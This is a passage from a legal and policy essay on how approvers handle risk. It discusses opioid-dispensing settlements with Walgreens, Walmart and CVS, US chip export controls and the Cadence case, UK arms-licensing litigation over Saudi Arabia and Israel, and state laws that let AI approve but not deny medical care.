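The duty to investigate warning signs assumes that pharmacists can do so. According to the US government, the pharmacy chain Walgreens made that difficult. The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M* summarises a January 2025 complaint alleging that Walgreens knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions between August 2012 and March 2023. These allegedly included trinities (an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant taken together), excessive quantities of opioids, and opioids dispensed well before the previous supply should have run out.

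The government alleged that Walgreens pressed pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly and did not give them the time they needed to confirm that each one was lawful. It also alleged that the company refused to share its internal data about prescribers with pharmacists and prevented them from warning one another about certain doctors.

If that is right, the missing data would have mattered a great deal. A pharmacist can ask a patient about an early refill without help from head office. But one of the red flags in the complaint was a doctor who prescribes the same drug in the same quantity to many people. The chain has the records of all those patients, while a pharmacist who sees three of them could write a careful and honest note on each prescription and still miss the pattern.

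Time pressure works in a similar way. Under the cost rule, checking is worthwhile when its burden is less than the expected harm of approving immediately. For a pharmacist working alone with a long queue, a ten-minute phone call is a heavy burden, but the company could reduce it by hiring another pharmacist. A rule that requires only the pharmacist to document the check does not shorten the queue, and may encourage notes like "OK per Dr A".

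A similar issue had come up in the Holiday case. The two CVS stores filled 45 prescriptions from a doctor whose registration DEA had revoked, some of them more than six months after the revocation took effect. CVS argued that its pharmacists relied on a company-wide system to check whether a doctor was registered. When an investigator said pharmacies could look this up on DEA's website, CVS representatives replied that the pharmacies had no internet access. DEA did not find this persuasive, since someone at the company surely had access.

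Walgreens settled in April 2025 for $300 million plus interest, to be paid over six years. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, half of the $300 million is a penalty for unlawful dispensing and half is restitution for claims that Walgreens made to federal health programmes. Walgreens agreed to pay another $50 million in full if it was sold or merged before its 2032 fiscal year, and otherwise in parts if its cash flow was high enough from 2028.

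Walgreens denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Its spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company strongly disagreed with "the government's legal theory". If "millions" of prescriptions means at least two million, $300 million is at most $150 each. The government based the amount on what Walgreens could afford, so it does not measure how much harm the government thought each approval did. Money3 had to pay far more, at A$310,000 a loan.

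The compliance terms may matter more than the money. For seven years, Walgreens must require pharmacists to confirm that a prescription for a controlled substance is valid before dispensing it, train them annually, and verify that it has enough staff for them to comply with the law. It must also block prescriptions from doctors it learns are writing illegitimate ones. A separate five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general adds board oversight and regular reports. The terms on staffing and blocking seem especially useful because they cover things a pharmacist at the counter cannot change.

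The Walmart case shows that written records are of little use if nobody reads them. According to DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026), Walmart's pharmacists had sent the company's compliance team thousands of forms explaining why they had refused to fill prescriptions. The forms were evidence that certain doctors were running pill mills, and would have helped pharmacists at other stores decide whether to fill those doctors' prescriptions. The government alleged that the team did not analyse them. One director wrote in an email that "driving sales and patient awareness" was a far better use of managers' time.

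Walmart settled in August 2026, without a finding of liability. It agreed to set up a hotline for reporting suspected illegal dispensing, monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns, and create a process for evaluating suspect prescribers.

Who is liable could also depend on what head office and the pharmacist each know. If the compliance team knows that a doctor runs a pill mill but the pharmacist does not, the pharmacist has not knowingly filled an invalid prescription. In its case against Walmart, the government alleged that members of the compliance team had themselves acted knowingly. This approach seems right, for the same reason that it made sense to treat Meta as the approver at Instagram. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by telling its pharmacists less.

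The government's suit against CVS, unsealed in December 2024, raises the staffing problem again. Hillary Estright, a former CVS pharmacy manager in Tennessee, began the case as a whistleblower. Insurance Journal's *CVS Accused of Illegal Opioid Dispensing in Whistleblower Suit* (2024) reports that the complaint accuses CVS of deliberately employing too few people to dispense drugs safely. CVS disputes this and objects that the government wants to impose "a shifting standard for pharmacy practice".

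In April 2025, CVS asked the federal court in Rhode Island to dismiss most of the claims. It argued that the government had left out key facts, including information about the doctors who wrote the prescriptions (Gavin, 2025, *CVS seeks dismissal of DOJ opioid lawsuit, citing lack of evidence*). The Fifth Circuit later required proof that a prescription was invalid when issued. That ruling should help CVS, although it does not bind a court in Rhode Island. The suit appears to be unresolved.

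## Licensing exports of weapons and advanced chips

Exports of weapons, and of civilian goods with military uses, also have two approvers. The exporter decides whether a sale needs a licence and whether anything about it looks suspicious. If the sale needs a licence, a government decides whether to grant one. The government knows more about foreign armies than the exporter does, but it examines only the sales that exporters bring to it, so when an exporter wrongly concludes that a sale needs no licence, the exporter alone has approved it.

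### What an American exporter has to check

The US Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods with military uses, including advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

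Several of the rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use or user is highly probable, which BIS can infer when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning others. This definition is much broader than the Fifth Circuit's reading of "knowingly" for pharmacists.

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance (Supplement 3 to Part 732 of the regulations), BIS tells exporters to look for red flags, ask about any they find, and reconsider the sale in light of the answers. If they still have doubts, they should drop the sale or take it to BIS. Red flags include a customer who will not say what a product is for and a product that does not suit the buyer, such as several sophisticated lasers ordered by a small bakery. BIS also tells firms not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing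 sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use.

In the United States, an exporter that sees no red flag can usually rely on what the customer says, while an Australian lender has to verify every borrower's finances. The American approach is cheaper, but it depends heavily on what the exporter notices. BIS also encourages exporters to check customers against a screening list that includes the Entity List, and to research unfamiliar customers thoroughly, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*.

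For some licence applications, the exporter must first obtain a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what purpose. For many exports to China, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issues this statement. A buyer who plans to divert the goods will presumably lie, so the statement is weak evidence of what will happen to the goods. But it commits the buyer to an account that investigators can later compare with the facts.

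Part 762 of the regulations requires exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and similar records for five years after the export, or after any later re-export or diversion they know of. The duty mostly covers records that already exist, so an exporter generally does not have to write down why it considered a red flag resolved, though without a written record it would struggle to prove that it had asked about it. An exporter can face a civil penalty for shipping without a required licence even if it did not know it needed one, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

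### Cadence's customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the US government put one of its customers, China's National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List. The university had used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*.

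Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. DLA Piper (2025) counts 56 unlicensed exports between 2015 and 2020, worth more than $45 million in total.

A simple check of names against the Entity List might have missed the alias, but Cadence admitted that employees of the subsidiary knew what they were doing, according to BIS (2025). The exports continued after someone acknowledged the university's listing in an email, according to the court documents described in Mondaq's *Technology Company Pleads Guilty to Export Control Violations, Agrees to $140M Fine*. Guidance on red flags helps an exporter that is unsure about a customer, but it does little when the staff already know the customer is restricted and want the sale.

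In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. BIS set a civil penalty of $95 million and the Justice Department a fine of $118 million, but both suspended part of the amount, leaving a combined total of just over $140 million. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports that Cadence must also complete two audits of its export compliance. The total is about three times the value of the 56 exports, or $2.5 million for each one. That ought to deter other companies, but it came ten years after the first shipments, and BIS never had the chance to refuse any of them.

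### Renting chips in another country

The United States already restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) issued an interim rule in November to stop this workaround, and it took effect on the 19th.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

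"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The performance of linked data centres is added together. If an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites, neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined 15.8 million does.

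A chip seller therefore has to find out about its customer's customers. The rule also applies after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for local users and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change. Data centres already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

The knowledge test is hard to apply to a seller who asked sensible questions and got false answers. BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whether or not the seller knows of a Chinese user, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent can be exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

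This gives the first decision to the government instead of the seller. It should catch some diversions that sellers would miss, but it also delays honest buyers. The Biden administration had planned a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November rule formally removes most of it.

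### When a government may license weapons

The Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain has ratified and the United States has not, sets rules for exporting conventional weapons. Article 6 forbids an export if the government knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For any other export, Article 7 requires the government to assess the risks before authorizing it.

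The government must first assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also assess whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a terrorism or organised crime offence, or a serious violation of human rights law or of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war. It then considers whether anything could reduce the risks, such as a programme agreed with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, it must refuse the export.

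The treaty does not define "overriding". Males and Steyn (2025) describe two readings in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*. The British government argued that a state may weigh the risk of violations against the export's benefits for peace and security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that a state must refuse if serious violations are more likely than not. The government's reading is close to the cost rule.

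Britain's licensing criteria are stricter on this point. Under Criterion 2(c), as it stood during the litigation over Saudi Arabia, the government had to refuse a licence if it saw "a clear risk" that the buyer might use the items in a serious violation of international humanitarian law. Possible misuse is enough, provided the risk of it is clear. Popplewell and Henshaw (2023), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, endorse an earlier ruling that political considerations are irrelevant to this test. In terms of the cost rule, Criterion 2(c) limits p, the chance that the approval is wrong, and disregards B, the benefit, so a valuable contract or an ally's goodwill cannot make up for a clear risk.

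### The question nobody answered

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing the Houthi rebels who had taken Yemen's capital. Britain continued to license arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged this in court that December, lost in 2017 and appealed.

By then UN experts and human rights organisations had reported many strikes on civilians. In August 2016 a bomb hit a hospital in the town of Abs and killed 19 people. Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and routinely sent the coalition the coordinates of its hospitals. The coalition's investigators said that the pilots had been following a vehicle and that the building was not marked as a hospital. Two months later, bombs hit a funeral in Sana'a and killed 132 people, according to the UN.

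Britain's Ministry of Defence recorded alleged breaches of international humanitarian law (IHL) in a database called the Tracker. Its first version included the question "IHL breach?" for each incident. Officials never answered the question and later removed it. Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019) concluded in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* that in early 2016 officials had either decided to stop assessing past violations or changed their position. The government had no document explaining why.

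The government argued that an exporting state is not a court, often lacks the facts about another country's air strikes, and has to judge future risk rather than past guilt. The judges accepted some of this. They thought the officials' work was generally "rigorous and robust", and agreed that nobody could reach a confident answer for every incident. But they held that it was irrational, and therefore unlawful, for ministers not to try.

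Their main reason is convincing. Ministers relied on Saudi assurances and on Britain's training of Saudi forces. Both were worth much less if violations were continuing, which ministers could not know without assessing past strikes.

The ruling required ministers to make the decision again. In the meantime, they could not issue new licences for equipment that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, as Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) explains. The ruling did not require Britain to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia, and CAAT had not asked for that.

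The unanswered question was valuable evidence because it showed that someone had once thought the matter worth asking about. The court would have learned less if the form had never included the question, which unfortunately gives officials a reason to leave awkward questions off their forms.

### The same answer with better reasons

On 7 July 2020 the government announced that it would resume licensing. This time a panel of a military lawyer, an airman and a specialist on Yemen had reviewed the incidents on the Tracker, which numbered 486 by October 2019. The panel first assessed whether each incident was likely to have happened, then rated a breach of humanitarian law as "possible" or "unlikely". For the licensing decision, ministers treated every "possible" breach as an established one.

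The panel did not have enough information to decide on about half of the credible allegations against Saudi Arabia. It rated more than four of the rest as unlikely breaches for each one it rated as a possible breach, so possible breaches made up no more than about a tenth of the credible allegations. Because these had happened at different times and for different reasons, the government called them "isolated incidents" and concluded that Saudi Arabia had the intention and capacity to comply with the law.

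Counting every possible breach was cautious, but the treatment of the undecided half was less so. Officials wrote in their decision paper that a reliable assessment was "difficult if not impossible" unless the coalition's own investigators had looked into the strike. The coalition could therefore make an incident less likely to count against it by not investigating. Ministers did have other evidence, including most of the Saudi air force's mission reports and a fall in credible allegations since 2015.

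CAAT sued again, arguing that ministers had no proper basis for finding so few violations or for seeing no pattern in them. Popplewell and Henshaw dismissed the claim in June 2023. They stressed that the question was whether the decision was reasonably open to the minister, not whether they would have made it themselves. CAAT could not see the secret evidence, and the judges gave some of their reasons in a closed judgment.

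The first ruling held up new licences for about a year and forced officials to assess the incidents, but it did not change the final decision. Written reasons allowed the courts to check whether ministers had asked the right question, but the courts left the answer to ministers as long as it was rational.

### F-35 parts for Israel

In September 2024 Britain suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. The Foreign Secretary called this "the only conclusion available to him". But the government exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet, unless it could identify them as going to Israel.

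Britain is the programme's second-largest supplier of parts. British parts go to assembly lines in three countries and to a shared pool of spares that Israel can draw on. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole programme, and that this disruption would have a "profound" effect on international peace and security.

Al-Haq challenged the exception, and in June 2025 Males and Steyn refused permission for judicial review. They declined to decide whether the exception broke the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions or the Genocide Convention. Parliament had not made the relevant treaty duties part of domestic law, and the judges thought that a decision so closely tied to defence and foreign relations belonged to ministers. If they had to review the decision, they would ask only whether the government's view of the treaties was tenable,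 and they thought it was.

Al-Haq had hoped to get around this obstacle by relying on Britain's licensing criteria, which say that the government will respect the treaty. The judges replied that the minister had not applied the criteria to the F-35 parts. He had instead announced special measures to Parliament, which the criteria allow. The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal in November 2025, and its summary of that decision, *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, relies on the same finding.

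Males and Steyn did consider whether the exception was irrational. They accepted that Britain could not simply order the programme's other members to keep British parts away from Israel. The independent lawyer who examined the secret evidence on Al-Haq's behalf conceded this too.

Al-Haq also complained that ministers had studied the harm of suspending exports in detail, but had not estimated how likely or how serious the harm to Palestinians would be if exports continued. The judges agreed that even the secret evidence contained no such estimate beyond the finding of a clear risk. They held that the minister could reasonably think an estimate would not have changed the decision. That may be right, since he gave enormous weight to the F-35 programme. But it is hard to be confident that the harm to Palestinians would not have changed the decision when nobody had estimated it.

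Ministers lost the Saudi case because they had not asked whether violations had taken place. They won the Israeli case after addressing that question, finding a clear risk, and allowing the exports anyway. A court can test an approval against a published policy, but it has much less to test against once a minister openly departs from that policy. Because the departure was public, Members of Parliament could object to it. That is a real form of accountability, but it does not help Al-Haq much if most of them support the minister.

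### What governments owe when they refuse

Exporters facing a refusal get much more explanation than anyone gets about an approval. Under Part 750 of the American regulations, BIS must notify the applicant in writing before it denies a licence. The notice must give the reasons and legal basis, the specific considerations as far as national security allows, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond before the denial and can appeal afterwards. In Britain, a refused applicant receives written reasons and has 28 days to appeal.

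A successful applicant does not need reasons for the decision, and the people the weapons might harm take no part in the procedure. In Britain an organisation can seek judicial review on their behalf, as CAAT and Al-Haq did. In the United States such review is mostly unavailable, because Congress exempted these export controls from the usual statute on judicial review and made licence applications confidential. The exemption also makes it harder for a refused exporter to go to court, but that exporter has at least seen the reasons and had a chance to answer them.

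The European Union requires an explanation for some approvals. Under its 2008 common position on arms exports, a member state that refuses a licence must tell the others why. If another member wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years, it must first consult the state that refused. If it then approves the sale, it must give that state a detailed explanation. This is a useful check on governments that would otherwise approve sales another member had refused, although the explanation does not go to the public.

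Requiring a full justification for every licence would be impractical, because British officials advise on about 16,000 applications a year and few would warrant a 47-page paper. The Saudi paper assessed one country's conduct, so officials could use it for many licences. The assessments of Israel worked similarly. When officials changed their view of Israel's commitment to the law in July 2024, ministers could suspend existing licences as well as refuse new ones.

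## The case for putting the safeguards on refusals

When the US government refuses an exporter a licence, it gives reasons and a chance to answer them, but a successful applicant simply receives the licence. Many lawmakers think refusals are the right place for these safeguards, and they have written similar rules for loans, medical treatment and decisions by AI systems.

A patient whose insurer will not pay for an operation may have to go without it. The patient is also arguing with a company that wrote the criteria, employs the reviewers and saves money by refusing. Supporters of this approach therefore think refusals should come with reasons, human review and appeals, while approvals should be quick, because slowing them down would hurt the same patients.

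When Washington State restricted insurers' use of AI in March 2026, the bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, said that only physicians should be able to deny care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm". Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) also quotes Representative Alicia Rule, who called the insurers' approval process "a barrier to care". The Colorado General Assembly declared in *House Bill 26-1139* that qualified clinicians should make coverage decisions, "particularly denials of care", and be accountable for them.

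Orwall's point about the oath would also justify safeguards on approvals, since a doctor can do harm by approving treatment that a patient does not need. A better argument is that the patient's own doctor, who has examined the patient, has already asked for the treatment. The insurer defers to that doctor when it approves the treatment and overrules the doctor when it refuses, so it seems reasonable to ask more of the insurer when it refuses.

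### Reasons for a refused loan

American credit law has put safeguards on refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rules on what lenders must tell applicants. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer, it must generally do so in writing, and either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. It cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

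The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be the ones it actually used. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, gives the example of a scoring system that marks someone down for the age of their car. The lender must disclose this even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. But it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. When a lender approves an application, it can satisfy the notification rule by handing over the card or the money.

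Putting the safeguards on refusals suits the law's purpose. An applicant who is told why they were refused can correct a mistake in their file, or may suspect that the stated reason is a cover for discrimination. A borrower given a loan they can't afford needs a different protection, which the ability-to-repay rule provides for most American mortgages.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use AI. It has since archived the circular, but Regulation B, which contains the requirement, makes no exception for complicated models. In 2026 the agency amended other parts of the regulation and removed the test under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its effects alone. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them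 to the notices that give applicants the reasons for a refusal.

### Two European rights

The wording of European law is less one-sided. In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. This covers approvals as well as refusals.

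The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations that rely on an exception need safeguards, which may include letting the person ask for human intervention, as Ireland's regulator explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. People are unlikely to use this right to challenge an approval, as with the similar right in the Consumer Credit Directive.

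The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. An early draft by the member states left that proposal out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on the wider data protection changes in October 2026. The European Parliament must also agree before the law changes.

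The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that control access to jobs or essential services. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

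The test depends partly on what the affected person thinks, so a borrower might be able to use it to challenge a loan they wanted at the time but later regretted. They would still have to connect the loan to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A third party harmed by an approval would have more trouble, because the right belongs to a person "subject to" the decision.

It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. Its original start date was 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment has postponed the rules for classifying these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, but it relies on that classification.

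### Medical care that AI may approve but not refuse

The clearest examples are American laws on prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. California passed an early one, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). It bans AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it is not medically necessary.

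In California, a notice of approval only has to name the treatment. If the insurer refuses, it must explain its reasons, describe the criteria it used and tell the patient how to file a grievance. It must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

Two other sentences in the California law could apply to approvals. One says that only a licensed professional may make "a determination of medical necessity". Read literally, it would also stop AI from approving care as medically necessary. Legislators probably did not mean that, because the same law lets only clinicians deny requests but allows an insurer's other staff to approve them. The other sentence requires insurers to ensure that an AI tool "does not directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". An AI tool that approved a dangerous and unnecessary operation would arguably break this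 rule.

In 2025, Arizona, Maryland and Texas restricted the use of AI to deny care, and more states did so in 2026. In Iowa, for example, AI may carry out the initial review of a request but may not be the sole basis for denying it, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, find that the year's laws on insurers share the principle that AI may assist, but an insurer cannot rely on it alone to deny care.

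#### A request for surgery in Washington

Suppose a doctor in Washington asks an insurer to cover spinal surgery, and the insurer's AI system reviews the request. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed both chambers with no votes against and took effect in June, allows algorithms to "process and approve" such requests. The surgery can therefore go ahead without anyone at the insurer reading the file.

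If the insurer wants to refuse because the surgery is not medically necessary, a licensed physician or other health professional must make that decision. This person must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The refusal must state the credentials and specialty of whoever had clinical oversight. For a request sent electronically with all the necessary information, the insurer has three days to decide, excluding holidays, or one day if the request is urgent.

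Under the Act, an AI system that approves requests must consider the patient's own history and circumstances where they apply, and cannot rely only on data about groups. The state's insurance commissioner can audit the insurer's procedures for using AI, and the insurer must periodically review the system's accuracy. But the Act defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, so these standards probably would not cover a fixed rule such as "approve every request under $1,000". The Act also does not require the insurer to state reasons or name a responsible person for an individual approval, whether it is made by AI or by a fixed rule.

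Once the insurer has approved the surgery, it cannot refuse to pay because it has changed its mind about medical necessity. It may revoke an approval only if the approval rested on a material misrepresentation or the patient's coverage has been lawfully cancelled. An insurer that approves carelessly will therefore pay for treatment it need not have covered, which gives it a good reason to build a careful system. But this Act does not require it to compensate a patient who suffers complications from unnecessary surgery.

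Insurers must also report their total approvals and denials each year, along with the treatments whose denials were most often reversed on appeal. They must report what share of their denials were made with the help of AI, but not what share of their approvals were. A survey of insurers described in the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* found that about three in four plans use AI to approve requests, while only 8–12% use it to support denials. Washington will therefore collect no figures on the more common use of AI.

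#### The same request in Colorado

Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets AI help review requests for care, "including expedited approvals". But a clinician or another regulated professional who is competent to judge the case must review and approve any refusal based on medical necessity.

Colorado requires more records than Washington. An insurer must ensure that its AI system produces and keeps documentation and audit logs that demonstrate compliance with the law. The law requires the system to base its determination on the patient's medical history and circumstances, as applicable, so the log for the spinal surgery would presumably have to show what information the system used. That is part of a documented justification, although it would not explain why the surgery was necessary.

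The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the duty to keep logs applies to fast approvals. That duty is in subsection (3), and the sentence that allows fast approvals begins "Notwithstanding subsection (3)", so an insurer could argue that these approvals are exempt. It seems more likely that legislators only wanted to make clear that insurers may use AI, but they could have said so without those words.

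#### How much the human adds

A human decision is a weak safeguard if the human barely reviews the case. Washington Senate Democrats say that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doctors were already involved in these denials, so a law that required only a human decision would not have stopped them. Washington's list of what the reviewer must consider sets a stricter requirement, which clearly could not be met in 1.2 seconds.

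Even a thorough reviewer can catch only wrongful refusals, because approved requests are never sent to them. Other states' laws have the same gap. Silverboard and colleagues report that Maryland's commissioner may investigate an insurer whose refusals increase significantly, but they mention no similar power to investigate a jump in approvals. Indiana is a partial exception. It bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims that no person has reviewed, which protects whoever pays the bill.

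#### Making approvals faster

States have also made approval easier. *Prior Authorization Reform Heats Up* (Sullivan, Celik and Killelea) describes an Indiana law under which a request is automatically approved if the insurer misses its deadline. Texas exempts doctors from prior authorization for a service if insurers have approved at least 90% of their requests for it. Large insurers have promised to approve most requests in real time by 2027.

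Indiana's rule approves some requests without anyone having considered the grounds for approval. This is tolerable mainly because the insurer could have prevented it by answering on time, and because a doctor has recommended the treatment. The Texas rule has a subtler weakness, because a 90% approval rate is good evidence that a doctor makes sensible requests only if the insurer reviewed them properly. Nearly every doctor will earn the exemption if an AI system approves almost all requests.

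### When approvers get blamed only for saying yes

Supporters of this view worry about how blame affects approvers, as well as about the person refused. An official who expects trouble over bad approvals but not over bad refusals can stay safe by refusing, which is called defensive refusal.

Economists have long made this argument about drug regulators. In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman compared two mistakes that an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make. If the official approves a drug that kills people, newspapers will identify the victims. If the official holds up a drug that would have saved more people, most of those who die will never know it could have helped them. The Friedmans concluded that even well-meaning officials would reject or delay too many good drugs.

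The FDA's most famous success fits this pattern. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. She received a presidential award for this and deserved it, but a president is very unlikely to honour a reviewer for approving a useful drug a year early.

Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards. He estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. The law may not explain the whole fall, because new drugs became scarcer in other countries too.

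The claim that nobody notices delay has also become less true. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to treatments, and in 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from manufacturers in return for meeting review deadlines. People who know they are waiting for a particular drug can organise, so the Friedmans' argument is stronger for drugs that patients have never heard of.

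#### Pain patients

Pharmacists and doctors face a similar choice with opioids. With her daily oxycodone quota at CVS, Jessica Merrill risked turning away patients in real pain. In 2019 the FDA warned that some patients had gone through withdrawal, had uncontrolled pain or died by suicide after their opioids were stopped suddenly.

Researchers have measured refusals by telephoning clinics and pharmacies. Lagisetty and colleagues called clinics in Michigan about a patient who took opioids for long-term pain, and about 40% said they would not take the patient on (*Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, 2019). Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) called pharmacies in American counties with many overdose deaths, and one in five would not dispense buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction.

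These results are worrying, but neither study quite measures how often pharmacies turn away pain patients for fear of blame. The Michigan study covered clinics, and the pharmacy study covered a treatment for addiction. Some of those who refused may have been afraid of regulators, while others may have disliked this kind of patient or found the work unprofitable. The figures also count every refusal, including a few that might have proved justified if the clinic or pharmacy had looked into the case.

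#### Borrowers

The evidence that legal risk leads to refusals is more direct for credit. When the American ability-to-repay rule took effect in 2014, a mortgage generally counted as a "qualified mortgage" only if the borrower's debt payments took up no more than 43% of their income. Lenders could still make loans above that limit, but without the legal protection that qualified mortgages carried. Mortgages that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy were exempt from the limit, so it mattered mostly for very large loans.

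*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) examines lending on either side of the limit. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but about 15% of the affected lending disappeared. Such a small increase would not have deterred that many borrowers, so some lenders had evidently stopped offering the loans rather than just charging for the extra risk.

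The study also estimated that the same reduction in borrowing would have lowered defaults only slightly during the housing crisis of the late 2000s, so the limit seems to have stopped many loans that borrowers would have repaid. But these borrowers were mostly well-off people buying expensive homes, and the study does not show how the rule affected poorer ones. It also tested the threat of liability together with a fixed limit, so a duty to write down reasons, with no limit and smaller penalties, might have a weaker effect.

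### What a duty to explain only refusals does to approvals

One objection is that approvals also hurt people, as unaffordable loans and the Instagram hijackings did. Medical approvals can also cost the public money. The federal government planned a pilot in six states, due to begin in January 2026, that uses AI and prior authorization to cut wasteful care in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The National Health Law Program, a patient advocacy group, is alarmed by the pilot, but without it providers would deliver the wasteful care and Medicare would pay for it.

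Nor can an approver always defer to the doctor who made the request. At a pill mill, the doctor's request is the problem.

There is also a worry about incentives. If a refusal requires a clinician's time, a letter and perhaps an appeal, while an approval requires nothing, then refusing has a price. Call it r. In the cost rule, refusing brought neither benefit nor harm, but now it brings a loss of r. The approver will therefore approve whenever

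p × H < (1 − p) × B + r

which is the same as p < (B + r) / (B + H). Take H = 50 and B = 1 again, and let r also be 1. The highest acceptable chance of a wrong approval rises from about 2% to 3.9%. The approver has learned nothing new about the applicants, but it will now approve some whom it would previously have refused.

Whether that is bad depends on which way the approver already leaned. The calculation assumes an approver that gives full weight to everyone's harms and benefits, and few organisations do. A health insurer saves money by refusing, so it probably refuses too often when left alone, and safeguards on refusals push it back towards the right threshold. A lender that collects fees on every loan, or a platform whose approvals hurt strangers, already leans towards approving, so the same safeguards make things worse. The case for putting safeguards only on refusals is therefore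 much stronger for health insurance than as a general rule, and it weakens as the approver gains more from approving.

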